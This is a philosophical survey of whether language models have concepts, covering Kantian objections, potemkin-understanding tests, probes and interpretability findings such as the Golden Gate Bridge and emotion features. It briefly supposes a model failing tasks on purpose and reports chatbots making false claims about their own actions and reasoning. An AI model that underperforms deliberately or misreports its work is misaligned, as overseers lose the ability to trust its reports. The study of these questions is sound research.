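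Browning's favourite example of a language model failing is from 2022. Asked how to get a couch onto the roof of a house without using the stairs or a pulley, the model suggested, among other things, inflating the couch so that it would float up, and lowering it from the bed of a truck. Both suggestions sound as though they belong in a discussion of moving heavy things, but the second would require getting the truck onto the roof first. He adds that language models do badly with films of billiard balls, puzzles about levers and pulleys, and simple video games. Programs such as AlphaZero play board games superbly, but they aren't language models, and a copy that has learned chess can't play Go.

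The couch question is poor evidence about the models of 2026. The question and its silly answers have also circulated for years, so even a sensible answer today would prove little. A fresh problem, such as the crate with the glass, the eggs and the iron pan, is a better test. Browning's other examples are harder to dismiss. Proving theorems and repairing programs require little sense of where a ball will roll, so a model could excel at both and still have poor intuitive physics.

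But someone can be bad at predicting how things will behave and still understand that the facts determine whether a prediction is right. A woman who has never seen snow may guess badly where a sledge will stop, but she knows that her guess is right only if the sledge stops there. Browning's examples mostly concern skill at prediction, whereas a speaker who makes claims chiefly needs this understanding. Agents show some signs of having it. When an agent runs its own program, the result doesn't depend on what the agent expected. If a test fails, the agent usually concludes that the program was wrong, but sometimes it works out that the program was right and the test was faulty, much as Sellars's necktie salesman learned to distrust the shop lights. A thermostat also responds to the world, but it can't treat its own reading as misleading.

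### A unified self

Kant held that a thinker can represent things as lasting only if the representations all belong to one mind. Browning adds that a speaker must answer for what she has said. People have to honour the contracts they made yesterday, and we rely on their claims and promises because we expect this of them.

A chatbot may promise to remind a customer of something in a week when it has no means of doing so, or claim to have read an article in a file it can't open. Browning considers such talk irresponsible in a strong sense and holds that nothing can be fully rational without being responsible. Löhr similarly argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions and promises always create commitments, so when a chatbot makes them, there is no responsible speaker where there should be one.

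It is also unclear who the speaker would be. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) points out that the people who write a model's training text disagree with each other, so there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything. The beliefs belong only to the individual writers it models in a given context. This argument is convincing for a model that has only been pretrained, which will continue an astrologer's column as readily as an astronomer's. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because engineers have trained it further to answer in one fairly consistent character.

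Engineers can also let chatbots schedule reminders, and agents keep notes during long tasks. Browning replies that when such a chatbot keeps its promise, the credit belongs mostly to the programmers. But people keep promises using diaries and alarm clocks that somebody else made. If a promised reminder arrives because the model made a note when it made the promise, it seems fair to say the model kept its word.

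The larger difficulty is that meaning what one says doesn't seem to require a self that lasts for weeks. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of new events, and would have forgotten a promise within minutes. He talked with researchers for decades, and nobody thought his words were meaningless. Kant did not infer a lasting self from the unity of thought. In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he imagines a series of substances, each passing its whole state on to the next, as one elastic ball passes its motion to another. The last substance would count all the earlier thoughts as its own. A chatbot that rereads the whole conversation before adding to it is a little like this series, though a Kantian can doubt whether passing on text is enough.

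So the unity that one judgement needs is much more modest than the reliability Browning describes. His other conditions also ask for too much, because they describe a fully rational speaker, while the prerequisite view requires only a speaker with concepts. A three-year-old reasons badly, contradicts herself and breaks her promises, yet she means it when she says she wants juice.

### Thoughts without intuitions

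Another Kantian doubt applies even to a model that never fails. Kant called thoughts without content empty, and he held that people get this content through the senses. A model that has learned only from text has never sensed anything, so a Kantian might call its thoughts empty even if it could combine FRAGILE and GLASS in every way that logic allows.

However, an empty thought may still be a thought. Kant distinguished thinking of an object from knowing it, and he held that we can think of God or an immortal soul although no intuition could show us either. On this reading, a text-only model might lack knowledge of glasses and still have thoughts about them. But Kant also held that concepts have no sense for us unless they relate to some possible intuition. FRAGILE does relate to possible intuitions, since people see and hear glasses break, though the model can't have those intuitions itself.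 A Kantian has to decide whether the thinker must be able to sense fragile things or whether it is enough that somebody could.

If a thinker needs abilities that a language model lacks, engineers might try to add them. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson suggests that when a system also takes in images, sound and video, the language model provides the concepts and so works rather like the faculty Kant called the understanding. He leaves open whether one can separate the understanding from the rest of the mind in this way.

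How much these additions would help depends on what intuitions are for. In Kant's theory, they bring particular things before the mind and confront it with something it didn't make up. A photograph lets a model make a judgement about this glass, with the chip in its rim, and not only about glasses in general. Scales connected to the model give it only a number, but one that depends on the parcel being weighed. A robot could turn the glass round, tap it, and find out that it is plastic. Each of these does part of what intuitions do, but none would be enough by itself to give the model concepts. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, senses the table leg it bumps into but presumably has no concept of a table.

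A Kantian might object that a camera delivers numbers, whereas an eye delivers sensations. Conscious experience would then be what is missing, and a robot's skill with glassware wouldn't show that it had any. But the optic nerve carries only patterns of electrical pulses, so the Kantian would also have to explain why those pulses can give rise to sensations and a camera's numbers can't.

### Whether a made thing can speak

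Some Kantians think that language models are the wrong sort of thing to speak at all. They draw on Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which contrasts a watch with a living thing. One wheel of a watch moves another, but the watch doesn't repair itself or produce other watches, and its purpose is in the mind of its maker. A tree grows, heals and reproduces by organising matter that it takes from outside. The argument about language models then runs:

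1. To assert, ask or promise something is to act.
2. To act is to do something intentionally, for an end of one's own.
3. The ends of an artefact all come from its makers and users.
4. A language model is an artefact.
5. So a language model can't assert, ask or promise anything.

One way to test whether a language model has ends of its own is to ask whether its bad results could be deliberate. A watch that runs slow is not trying to make its owner late. A shop assistant who advises a customer to post a wine glass in an envelope may have misunderstood, or he may want the glass to break. On this argument, a chatbot that gives the same advice has only malfunctioned. That is a reasonable explanation of most bad advice from chatbots. But if a model did certain tasks badly only when they conflicted with principles it defended elsewhere, and did equally difficult tasks well, it would make sense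 to ask whether it was failing on purpose.

The third step is the weakest. An end that came from someone else can still be one's own. Children get many of their ends from their parents, and an interpreter at a trial speaks for other people all day and still performs actions. Defenders of the argument can reply that people and animals have at least one end that nobody gave them, staying alive. But it isn't clear why this should matter to meaning, since a watch that could repair itself would be no closer to telling anybody that it was noon.

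Language models also differ from watches in how they come to work. A watchmaker decides what each wheel will do, but no engineer decided which part of a language model should work out what "it" refers to. The parts developed these functions during training. Engineers still set the training goal, so this difference doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the comparison with a watch less persuasive.

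The intentions that speech requires may also be minimal. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) considers an implicit intention to use a name as one's community does, which a speaker can have without reflecting on it. The paper leaves open whether language models have this intention, though ordinary speakers obviously do and ants obviously don't.

Even if the artefact argument succeeds, its conclusion is only about speaking. A model could have no ends of its own and perform no speech acts, yet still have concepts. To conclude that it has no concepts, one would also need the premise that only a thing with its own ends can think.

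### Using a word without a fault

Seo (2024) is more cautious in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective*, arguing that even if a model used a word correctly in every case, as people do, that would not prove that it had implemented the concept. Seo's main example is "I". Language models use the word easily because they have read it so often, but having a concept of oneself may involve abilities outside language. For example, an animal escaping from a predator has to tell its own movement from the predator's. In a small experiment, Seo gave a network a simple version of this problem by training it to judge a ball's speed from images taken by a moving camera. The experiment doesn't show that the network had any concept of itself, and Seo doesn't claim otherwise.

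Seo also describes how a system could get the right answer without the right concept. A program that sorts pictures into cars, cats and dogs might recognise only cars and cats, and label everything else "dog". It would sort pictures of all three correctly, but it would also label a picture of a horse "dog".

Seo argues that no final test could exclude such cases, because Kant held that we can't completely define concepts like GOLD. One person thinks of its colour and weight, another also of its chemistry, and without a complete definition nobody can list everything that a system with the concept must be able to do. This is true, but it applies equally to people, and it only rules out certainty. We have excellent evidence that a jeweller has the concept GOLD, even though nobody can prove it with a complete checklist.

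Another worry concerns the modality of a judgement, Kant's term for whether it presents something as possible, actual or necessary. A network's last step usually turns its results into probabilities, and Seo thinks this makes us treat everything it produces as a judgement about what is possible. If so, a chatbot could never flatly claim that the glass *is* fragile. But these are probabilities of words. A model might give "fragile" 60 per cent and "delicate" 30 per cent because either word would do, and that would show no doubt about the glass.

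### Fazi and Denson on the model's world

M. Beatrice Fazi draws a much more favourable conclusion from Kant, arguing in 2024 that language models perform a kind of synthesis in his sense. On her account, their text is "synthetic" because they put it together, not because it is fake. Denson quotes her claim that a model, having no access to the outside world, builds a representation that is "not the world as such but a world". The model can connect "sea" with the Italian "mare", but not with memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

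Denson accepts the synthesis but rejects the separate world. He uses Davidson's argument against the idea that people could have wholly different conceptual schemes. We can recognise something as a language only if we can translate a good deal of it, and we can translate it only by assuming that its speakers mostly talk about the same things as we do. That assumption also lets us identify particular mistakes. When a chatbot invents a book, we call this an error because we take it to be talking about the books in our world. Denson would also give up Kant's demand for a single unified subject. He prefers Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that experience can be coherent before there is any "I" to have it.

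In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi replies by insisting on unity, but the unity of a structure rather than of a self. She holds that a book the model invents is an error only for human readers, and that for the model, its output is true to the extent that it agrees with the model's own representations.

Denson's argument about error is the stronger one. If agreement with its own representations made a model's statements true, the model could hardly ever be wrong, and Kant's contrast between "I feel a weight" and "The body is heavy" would disappear. A world of this kind also leaves out cases where an agent runs a program and has to accept a result it didn't expect. But Denson's position doesn't show that models have concepts either. He says that whether models produce real language is the point in dispute. A model's sentences are about our world, but so are the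 sentences in a phrase book, which doesn't think.

Fazi's position is compatible with the sceptics'. She says that recognising a model's output as real language need not mean that the model understands anything, and she reserves judgement on whether it could. In Kant's theory, synthesis yields a judgement only when a thinker combines representations under concepts. To argue from a model's synthesis to its having concepts, one would have to show that the model combines representations in this way. Coherent structure isn't enough, since a railway timetable has that too.

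### Whether any success could count

Suppose a model can't work out how to get a couch onto a roof, and a Kantian concludes that it lacks concepts. A later model solves the problem, and he says it has only become more fluent. Critics can fairly complain that if he treats every success this way, nothing a model does could falsify his position.

His use of the failures would then be mistaken too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has a certain concept and a 50 per cent chance that the model will pass a test. If a failure would lower her 40 per cent to 20, a pass must raise it to 60, because the two results must average to her original 40. If a pass would leave it at 40, a failure should too.

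The charge applies to the extra premise that chatbots have no concepts, not to the prerequisite view itself, which is a claim about what it is to mean something. Arguments about judgement bear on that claim, as does evidence from people with aphasia or without a conventional language. Chatbots hardly bear on it, since someone can accept it and still think that chatbots have concepts.

Browning mostly avoids taking an unfalsifiable position. He names particular abilities that he says models lack, so he must count it in a model's favour if the model handles negation, predicts where a billiard ball will go and learns an unfamiliar game. He also expects that some kind of machine will one day have a mind, though he doubts that it will be a language model. His position is closest to unfalsifiable when he discusses the unified self, because he gives the programmers most of the credit for any promise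 that a model keeps.

It can be fair to set a harder test after a success. The researchers who gave crows new problems with hooks had a good reason, since a bird might have learned a single trick. It is also reasonable to discount an answer that a model could have read somewhere, as long as one can describe a test that avoids this problem. But it is unfair to dismiss a success only because a machine achieved it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* warns against holding models to a higher standard than children, who may have no clear idea of their speech community and still manage to refer to things. One can check for a double standard by applying the same dismissal to a person. A student who knows about inflation only from what economists have written still has the concept INFLATION, so learning from other people's text can't by itself show that a model lacks it.

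Enthusiasts can protect their position in the same way, by excusing every failure as the kind of mistake people make too. They also need to say which failures would change their minds.

The artefact argument is different because it holds that being an artefact is enough to prevent something from speaking, so no performance could count against it. That isn't a fault in itself, since philosophers often argue about what is possible at all. But the argument then depends entirely on its claim about where ends come from. Anyone who relies on it can't also cite the couch example as evidence, because a model that got the couch onto the roof would not have changed their mind.

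## Tests for concepts that do not rest on fluency

People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one too. Teachers infer the second ability from the first because they can't test a student on every poem. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same inference is reliable for language models.

### Defining a concept and then applying it

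One of their examples concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. A person who knew both things would be very unlikely to end the line that way.

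Mancoridis and colleagues use a simple theory of exams to explain why this matters. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and one such function is correct. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that is correct on those questions is correct everywhere. For example, a student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong, and every haiku she writes will be wrong in the same way, so one question reveals her mistake. Exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few, orderly ways. A model that can misunderstand in other ways could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine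 the Great.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example of its own, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The table shows how often the answers were wrong. (The paper doubles its figures for judging examples, so that 1 means guessing. These are the plain error rates, and guessing would give 50 per cent in the first column.)

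| Model | Judging examples | Producing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Another test measured whether models were consistent. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its own text fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so at most 2 per cent of the time.

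A more general test gave less encouraging results for those two. Models wrote new questions on a topic, wrote both correct and deliberately slightly wrong answers, and then graded them. About a third of the time, o3-mini's grade did not match whether it had been trying to answer correctly. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model might also pass a wrong answer without noticing. But some of the disagreements may have causes other than misunderstanding. A model trying to write a slightly wrong answer may write a right one by accident, and a lenient grader may let small errors through even though it understands the topic.

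An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people. The critic also objects that no people took the tests. Both points are fair. Without a human comparison, we can't tell how much of the 28 or 40 per cent is peculiar to machines. Some of the psychology examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and it must sometimes be hard to judge whether such a post shows a particular bias. The researchers had partly anticipated the first objection by also requiring a model to judge several examples correctly, but this improved its performance on further examples only modestly. Even the critic doubts that people who could define these concepts would fail as often as the models did.

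The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, so the error rates are a poor guide to chatbots of late 2026. The method is still useful because it compares one ability with another, and a model earns no credit for sounding knowledgeable.

A failure of this kind is harder to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reject the comparison with a fake village, because a model that can explain a rhyme scheme and spot a faulty rhyme has something behind the façade. They describe a language model as many mechanisms working in parallel, some much better than others. The model may fail because it lacks a good mechanism, but it may also have one that stays inactive, receives a garbled version of the problem, is overridden by worse mechanisms, or runs out of room to compute.

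Their best example is a small model that other researchers had trained on the turns taken by Manhattan taxis. It almost always produced legal turns, but it did badly when the researchers forced it to take detours, and sometimes its answers implied streets that could not exist. The researchers concluded that it had nothing like a true map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from the model's inner activity. They found that the part that located the taxi on the map became unreliable on unfamiliar routes, which the wrong turns alone could not have shown.

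### Three steps for finding a representation

Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether a model's inner state represents something. Their example is grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to track that the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular.

Researchers first check whether the model's inner activity carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. They train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts this from the inner activity alone. If it predicts well on new sentences, the information is there.

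The second step is to check whether the model uses that information. A state could carry it and play no part in the answer, as a car's paint may show its age without affecting how it runs. So researchers erase the information about grammatical number and leave the rest of the activity alone. If the model then writes "The keys to the cabinet is", it was relying on the erased information.

The third step is to examine mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe shows that the inner state was set to *plural*, and resetting it to *singular* corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it had represented the subject as plural.

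This last step matters because a representation must be able to be wrong. A frog's brain cell that fires at flies, and occasionally at bees, might represent flies, in which case its firing is sometimes mistaken, or it might represent flies-or-bees, in which case it never is. Deciding between these requires a theory of what the cell is for. Many philosophers look to the history that shaped it, which is evolution for a frog and training for a language model. The three steps therefore can't establish by themselves that a state represents something, but they can test such a theory's claim about what it represents.

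A model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of a board, does well on the first two steps. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that researchers could use probes of the model's activity to determine whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers altered the activity to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board.

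Probes can also mislead. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. Suppose a probe has instead learned to detect word pairings that are common in encyclopedias. It will correctly label "Paris is the capital of France" true and "Rome is the capital of France" false. Adding "not" to each sentence reverses which one is true but leaves the word pairings unchanged, so the probe gets both wrong, while random guessing would be right half the time.

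A high score on the first step therefore doesn't justify the name researchers give their finding. Herrmann and Levinstein went on to propose that a state counts as belief-like only if it is accurate, treats a statement and its negation consistently, can be read in the same way across different subjects, and guides what the model says.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A probe finds only what researchers have decided to look for. Another method lets them discover what a model keeps track of. Single units in the network are hard to interpret, because most respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rebuild the model's activity *h* from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

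*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *a* measures how active that direction is and is usually zero. A direction that responds to one thing or property across many different inputs is called a *feature*. To test what a feature does, researchers can set its *a* to a chosen value and let the model continue.

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this feature as its main example. The feature was *sensitive* to the bridge, activating for its name, indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions in other languages and photographs. It was also *specific*, since only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its strongest activations, while other bridges and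 San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly. Sensitivity alone would also fit a feature for bridges or famous sights in general.

So the feature does well on the first step. For the second step, Templeton and colleagues set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum. Claude then brought every conversation back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually said it had none, but now it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables.

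Raising Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum changes what the model writes in a way that fits the feature's label. This is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature, because the feature never reaches that level in ordinary conversation, and so strong an intervention could change the output whatever the feature's usual role. Turning the feature off would be more informative if Claude could then no longer say which orange bridge is in San Francisco but could still answer questions about Brooklyn.

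The third step requires explaining a mistake that the model made by itself. The experiment with the amplified feature doesn't do this, because researchers induced the error. Tourists often mistake Lisbon's red suspension bridge for the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. If Claude made the same mistake about a photograph, researchers could check whether the Golden Gate feature was active, turn it down, and see whether Claude then named the right city.

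A medical case that Queloz and Beckmann discuss is closer to normal use. Anthropic researchers described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers traced which features had activated which, they found that the symptoms led to features for preeclampsia, and these led to the answer. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits its second diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts. Claude had inferred the symptom from a condition that nobody had named, rather than just from how often "visual disturbances" appears near the words in the description in medical texts. However, the tracing covers only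 one question and doesn't capture everything that happened in the model.

### Finding the concept from its description

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how models organise a large number of concepts. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model saw example descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then had to supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the expected word 79.5 per cent of the time with one example and 89.5 per cent with 24. Another 66 models showed similar trends, and larger ones generally did better.

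A model trained on dictionaries might find the word for a description by matching it to a remembered definition. To test that, the researchers gave the model a false entry that paired a correct description with a meaningless label, such as a random string, and then asked for the word that fit the same description. When given only the false entry, the model copied the label. As they added correct entries for *other* concepts, it gave the real word more often, so it wasn't just copying the nearest match. It could still have used remembered definitions, however, because correct entries for other words show that the task is to give real words.

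The researchers then measured the distance between every pair of inner states that the descriptions produced. This gave a table of similarities, in which GLASS and EGGSHELL, for example, might be close together and both far from PAN. They compared the tables that LLaMA3-70B produced after different numbers of examples. The correlation with the table produced after 120 examples was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. The model therefore arranged its concepts in much the same way whichever examples it had seen.

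The arrangement also resembles how people judge similarity. On a standard list of word pairs, the model's similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, against 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed position. The model's states predicted which of three pictures people had picked as the odd one out 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and the best older method in this comparison reached 50 per cent, so the gain over that method is small. Xu and colleagues also report a close match with activity in human brains.

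These results are good evidence that text alone can teach a model how thousands of ordinary things resemble each other. But they mostly concern the first of Millière and Buckner's three steps. Models whose similarities were closer to LLaMA3-70B's also did better on reasoning tests, but that may be because larger and better-trained models do better on both measures. To show that a model reasons *with* this structure, researchers would have to move its internal state for GLASS closer to its state for PAN and check whether its advice on packing glasses becomes less careful.

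### Concepts of emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic intervened in this way in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

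To check that the emotion directions responded to meaning, they wrote messages that differed only in a number. In one, a user mentions having taken a certain dose of Tylenol for back pain. The directions responded differently to safe and dangerous doses, which a direction that only detected emotional vocabulary could not have done.

The researchers then asked Claude to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high. When the researchers added that direction to the model's internal activations while it read about an activity, the activity's score rose by 212 points on average. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen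 an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the more strongly an emotion was associated with high scores, the more adding it tended to raise scores (a correlation of 0.85).

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) casts doubt on even the functional claim, on the grounds that emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas the patterns in Claude only change what it writes.

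The objection doesn't affect the claim that Claude has *concepts* of emotions. A nurse who thinks that a patient is afraid uses the concept AFRAID without being afraid herself. Adding the "blissful" direction to a description of an activity may lead the model to treat the activity as blissful, and so to prefer it. That would be a use of the concept BLISSFUL. The evidence for it would be stronger than the evidence from the Golden Gate experiment, because the researchers found the direction active in ordinary conversations and predicted the effects of adding it.

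### Real structure mixed with shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings about the insides of models into three levels of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding requires features that connect the many ways one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate feature does. *State-of-the-world* understanding requires factually correct connections between features, such as one from Michael Jordan to basketball. *Principled* understanding requires a compact procedure that covers many facts, so the model doesn't have to store each one.

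Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Queloz and Beckmann describe, has a procedure of the third kind. To find the month six months after August, it turns the months into numbers, adds 8 and 6, and converts 14 back into February. The same 28 units do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They represent a number as a position on several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 lands in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but a circle with twenty positions separates these four numbers. The model can identify the answer by combining circles with different numbers of positions.

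Both papers warn that such procedures exist alongside much cruder ones. Researchers trained a model that reliably told favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. But it relied on the names of actors, which happened to go with good or bad reviews in the training data, and replacing an actor's name often reversed its classification. Its success was therefore no evidence that it understood the reviews. Later work on the Othello model likewise suggests that it adds up many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than following one consistent method.

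A model that uses a shortcut may still understand something. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one pathway that estimates an answer near 92 and another that works out only that the last digit is 5. Neither could do the sum alone, but together they give 95. Queloz and Beckmann call it a fallacy to dismiss such a method because its parts are crude. The film reviewer's shortcut fails when the actors change, whereas Claude's two pathways correct each other. When asked how it had done the sum, however, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. So a model's account of how it uses a concept can be unreliable.

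### Whether a feature is a concept

A feature resembles a concept in one important way, since it groups very different inputs together. That can't be enough to make it a concept, because a smoke alarm also groups burning toast with burning curtains. The alarm's response leads only to a noise, whereas the preeclampsia features led to different conclusions depending on what else was active.

The "preeclampsia feature" is a group of features with slightly different contents that play about the same part, and researchers often combine such groups to make their diagrams readable. A concept is therefore more likely to correspond to a group of features, along with the ways the model uses them, than to a single direction. This needn't count against the model, since a person's concept of preeclampsia presumably doesn't sit in one brain cell either.

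Combination is a harder problem. Suppose that features for GLASS, SUITCASE, FRAGILE and HEAVY are all active. The same features would be active whether the glass is fragile and the suitcase heavy or the other way round. Evans's generality constraint requires a thinker to be able to think both thoughts, so the model needs to connect each property with the right thing. Millière and Buckner report that, on some tasks, models do this by adding a kind of tag to their inner states. The states for the glass and its fragility carry one tag, and the states for the suitcase and its weight carry another. This is better evidence that a model meets the generality constraint than any number of well-formed sentences, because it shows how the model could distinguish the two combinations.

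As with the frog, whether a feature can be *mistaken* depends on its function. If training selects features only for predicting words, the Golden Gate feature may be about the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and its synonyms rather than the bridge. For this reason, Butlin denied that GPT-3 represents the world. Mollo and Millière reply that post-training, which favours factually accurate answers, can give inner states the function of tracking facts. Their reply is convincing to the extent that the people who rank the answers know the facts.

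### Lavender by the front door

Nicholas Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* offers a more demanding account of concepts, which Fisher applies to language models in *Distinctively Human*. On this account, people use a concept such as LAVENDER in two ways. They use it in general reasoning, for example to infer from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple. They also use it to draw on what the senses, the emotions and the systems that control movement have stored about lavender. A woman deciding whether to plant some by her front door can picture it there, imagine the bees, and remember that it grows well in the sun. Shea calls this "plug and play", because she plugs the concept into these other systems and they play out the scene.

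Fisher argues that language models fail this requirement because they can't see, smell or pick lavender, and therefore can't simulate doing so. She also thinks they have no long-term store of knowledge about lavender, and only generate probable text that happens to express the facts.

Her second argument is weak. Research on features has found lasting connections inside models, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball, that help produce their answers. These look much like stored knowledge. Her first argument is stronger, though it applies less well to models that take in pictures. Such a model may respond to a photograph of lavender and to the word with the same feature, as Claude did with the Golden Gate Bridge. But this doesn't show that the model can picture lavender by a door it has never seen.

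Models also seem to rely on words more than people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts. Language models gave verbal associations much more often than people did, and larger models' answers weren't noticeably closer to people's. This supports the view that a model's conception of JUSTICE, say, differs from ours. It isn't strong evidence that the model lacks the concept, because two people with the same concept can think of very different things when they hear the word.

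In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea accepts that current models don't simulate scenes as people do, but doubts that plug and play is essential to having a concept. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that researchers can define in several ways. They could require the whole human arrangement, including working memory and links to the senses, or only representations that a thinker can freely combine. Under the second definition, young children, some animals and some computer systems might have concepts. Shea also suggests that Fisher's requirement may be easier to meet than it seems. If a model has learned from text how similar colours are to each other, it may have a small special-purpose system in which it could run simulations about colour.

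Shea's answer is reasonable, and the case of people born blind supports it. A woman born blind can't picture lavender, but we wouldn't say she lacks the concept. Fisher could reply that she can smell and feel it. But then a concept needs a connection to at least one sense, no matter which, and a model that takes in photographs may already have such a connection.

### What each theory would accept as proof

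Suppose researchers find a feature in a chatbot that responds to eggshells, thin ice and wine glasses, in several languages and in photographs, but not to cast-iron pans. When they suppress the feature, the chatbot advises a customer to pack her glassware under the dumb-bells. When the chatbot makes the same mistake without intervention, the feature is inactive, and activating it corrects the advice. These findings would satisfy all three of Millière and Buckner's steps, but philosophers would still disagree about whether the chatbot has the concept FRAGILE.

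The result would impress Fodor most if the same feature appeared in many kinds of thought, since he requires that the chatbot be able to think of things as fragile. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because his point about triangles and three-sided figures applies to probes as well as to sorting tasks. Interventions might give better evidence. If strengthening a feature for such figures made the model talk about angles and not about sides, most people would say that the feature stood for triangles. But Fodor denied that having a concept depends on its connections with other concepts, so for him even this would be evidence and not proof. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's bad rhyme doesn't show that it lacks the concept of rhyme.

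On the ability account, the bad rhyme matters a great deal, and much more than the feature, because the test is whether the chatbot keeps applying the concept correctly in cases unlike any it has met. Looking inside the chatbot helps only to predict how it will do in those cases. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar division over machine understanding. Some accounts treat successful performance as enough, while others also require suitable inner representations, so the same model can understand on one account but not on another.

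Peacocke would ask why the model makes the inferences it does. For logical concepts such as AND, the reason has to be the form of the inference, which researchers can test by changing an argument's content while keeping its form. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model that was more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than one concluding that some apples are institutions. Researchers found a mechanism inside the model that responded to the form of arguments, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the sentences could override it. On a strict reading of Peacocke, the model doesn't yet find the steps compelling because of their form, while on a lenient reading it does, but the other mechanisms interfere. Similar interference often happens in people, who accept bad arguments more readily when they like the conclusion.

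Brandom's theory gives inner evidence the smallest role. His test is whether the chatbot can answer for its claim that the glass is fragile. If it could do so reliably, and researchers searched its inner activity and found no feature for fragility, the search would show only that it does not need one, and Brandom would have no reason to deny that it has the concept.
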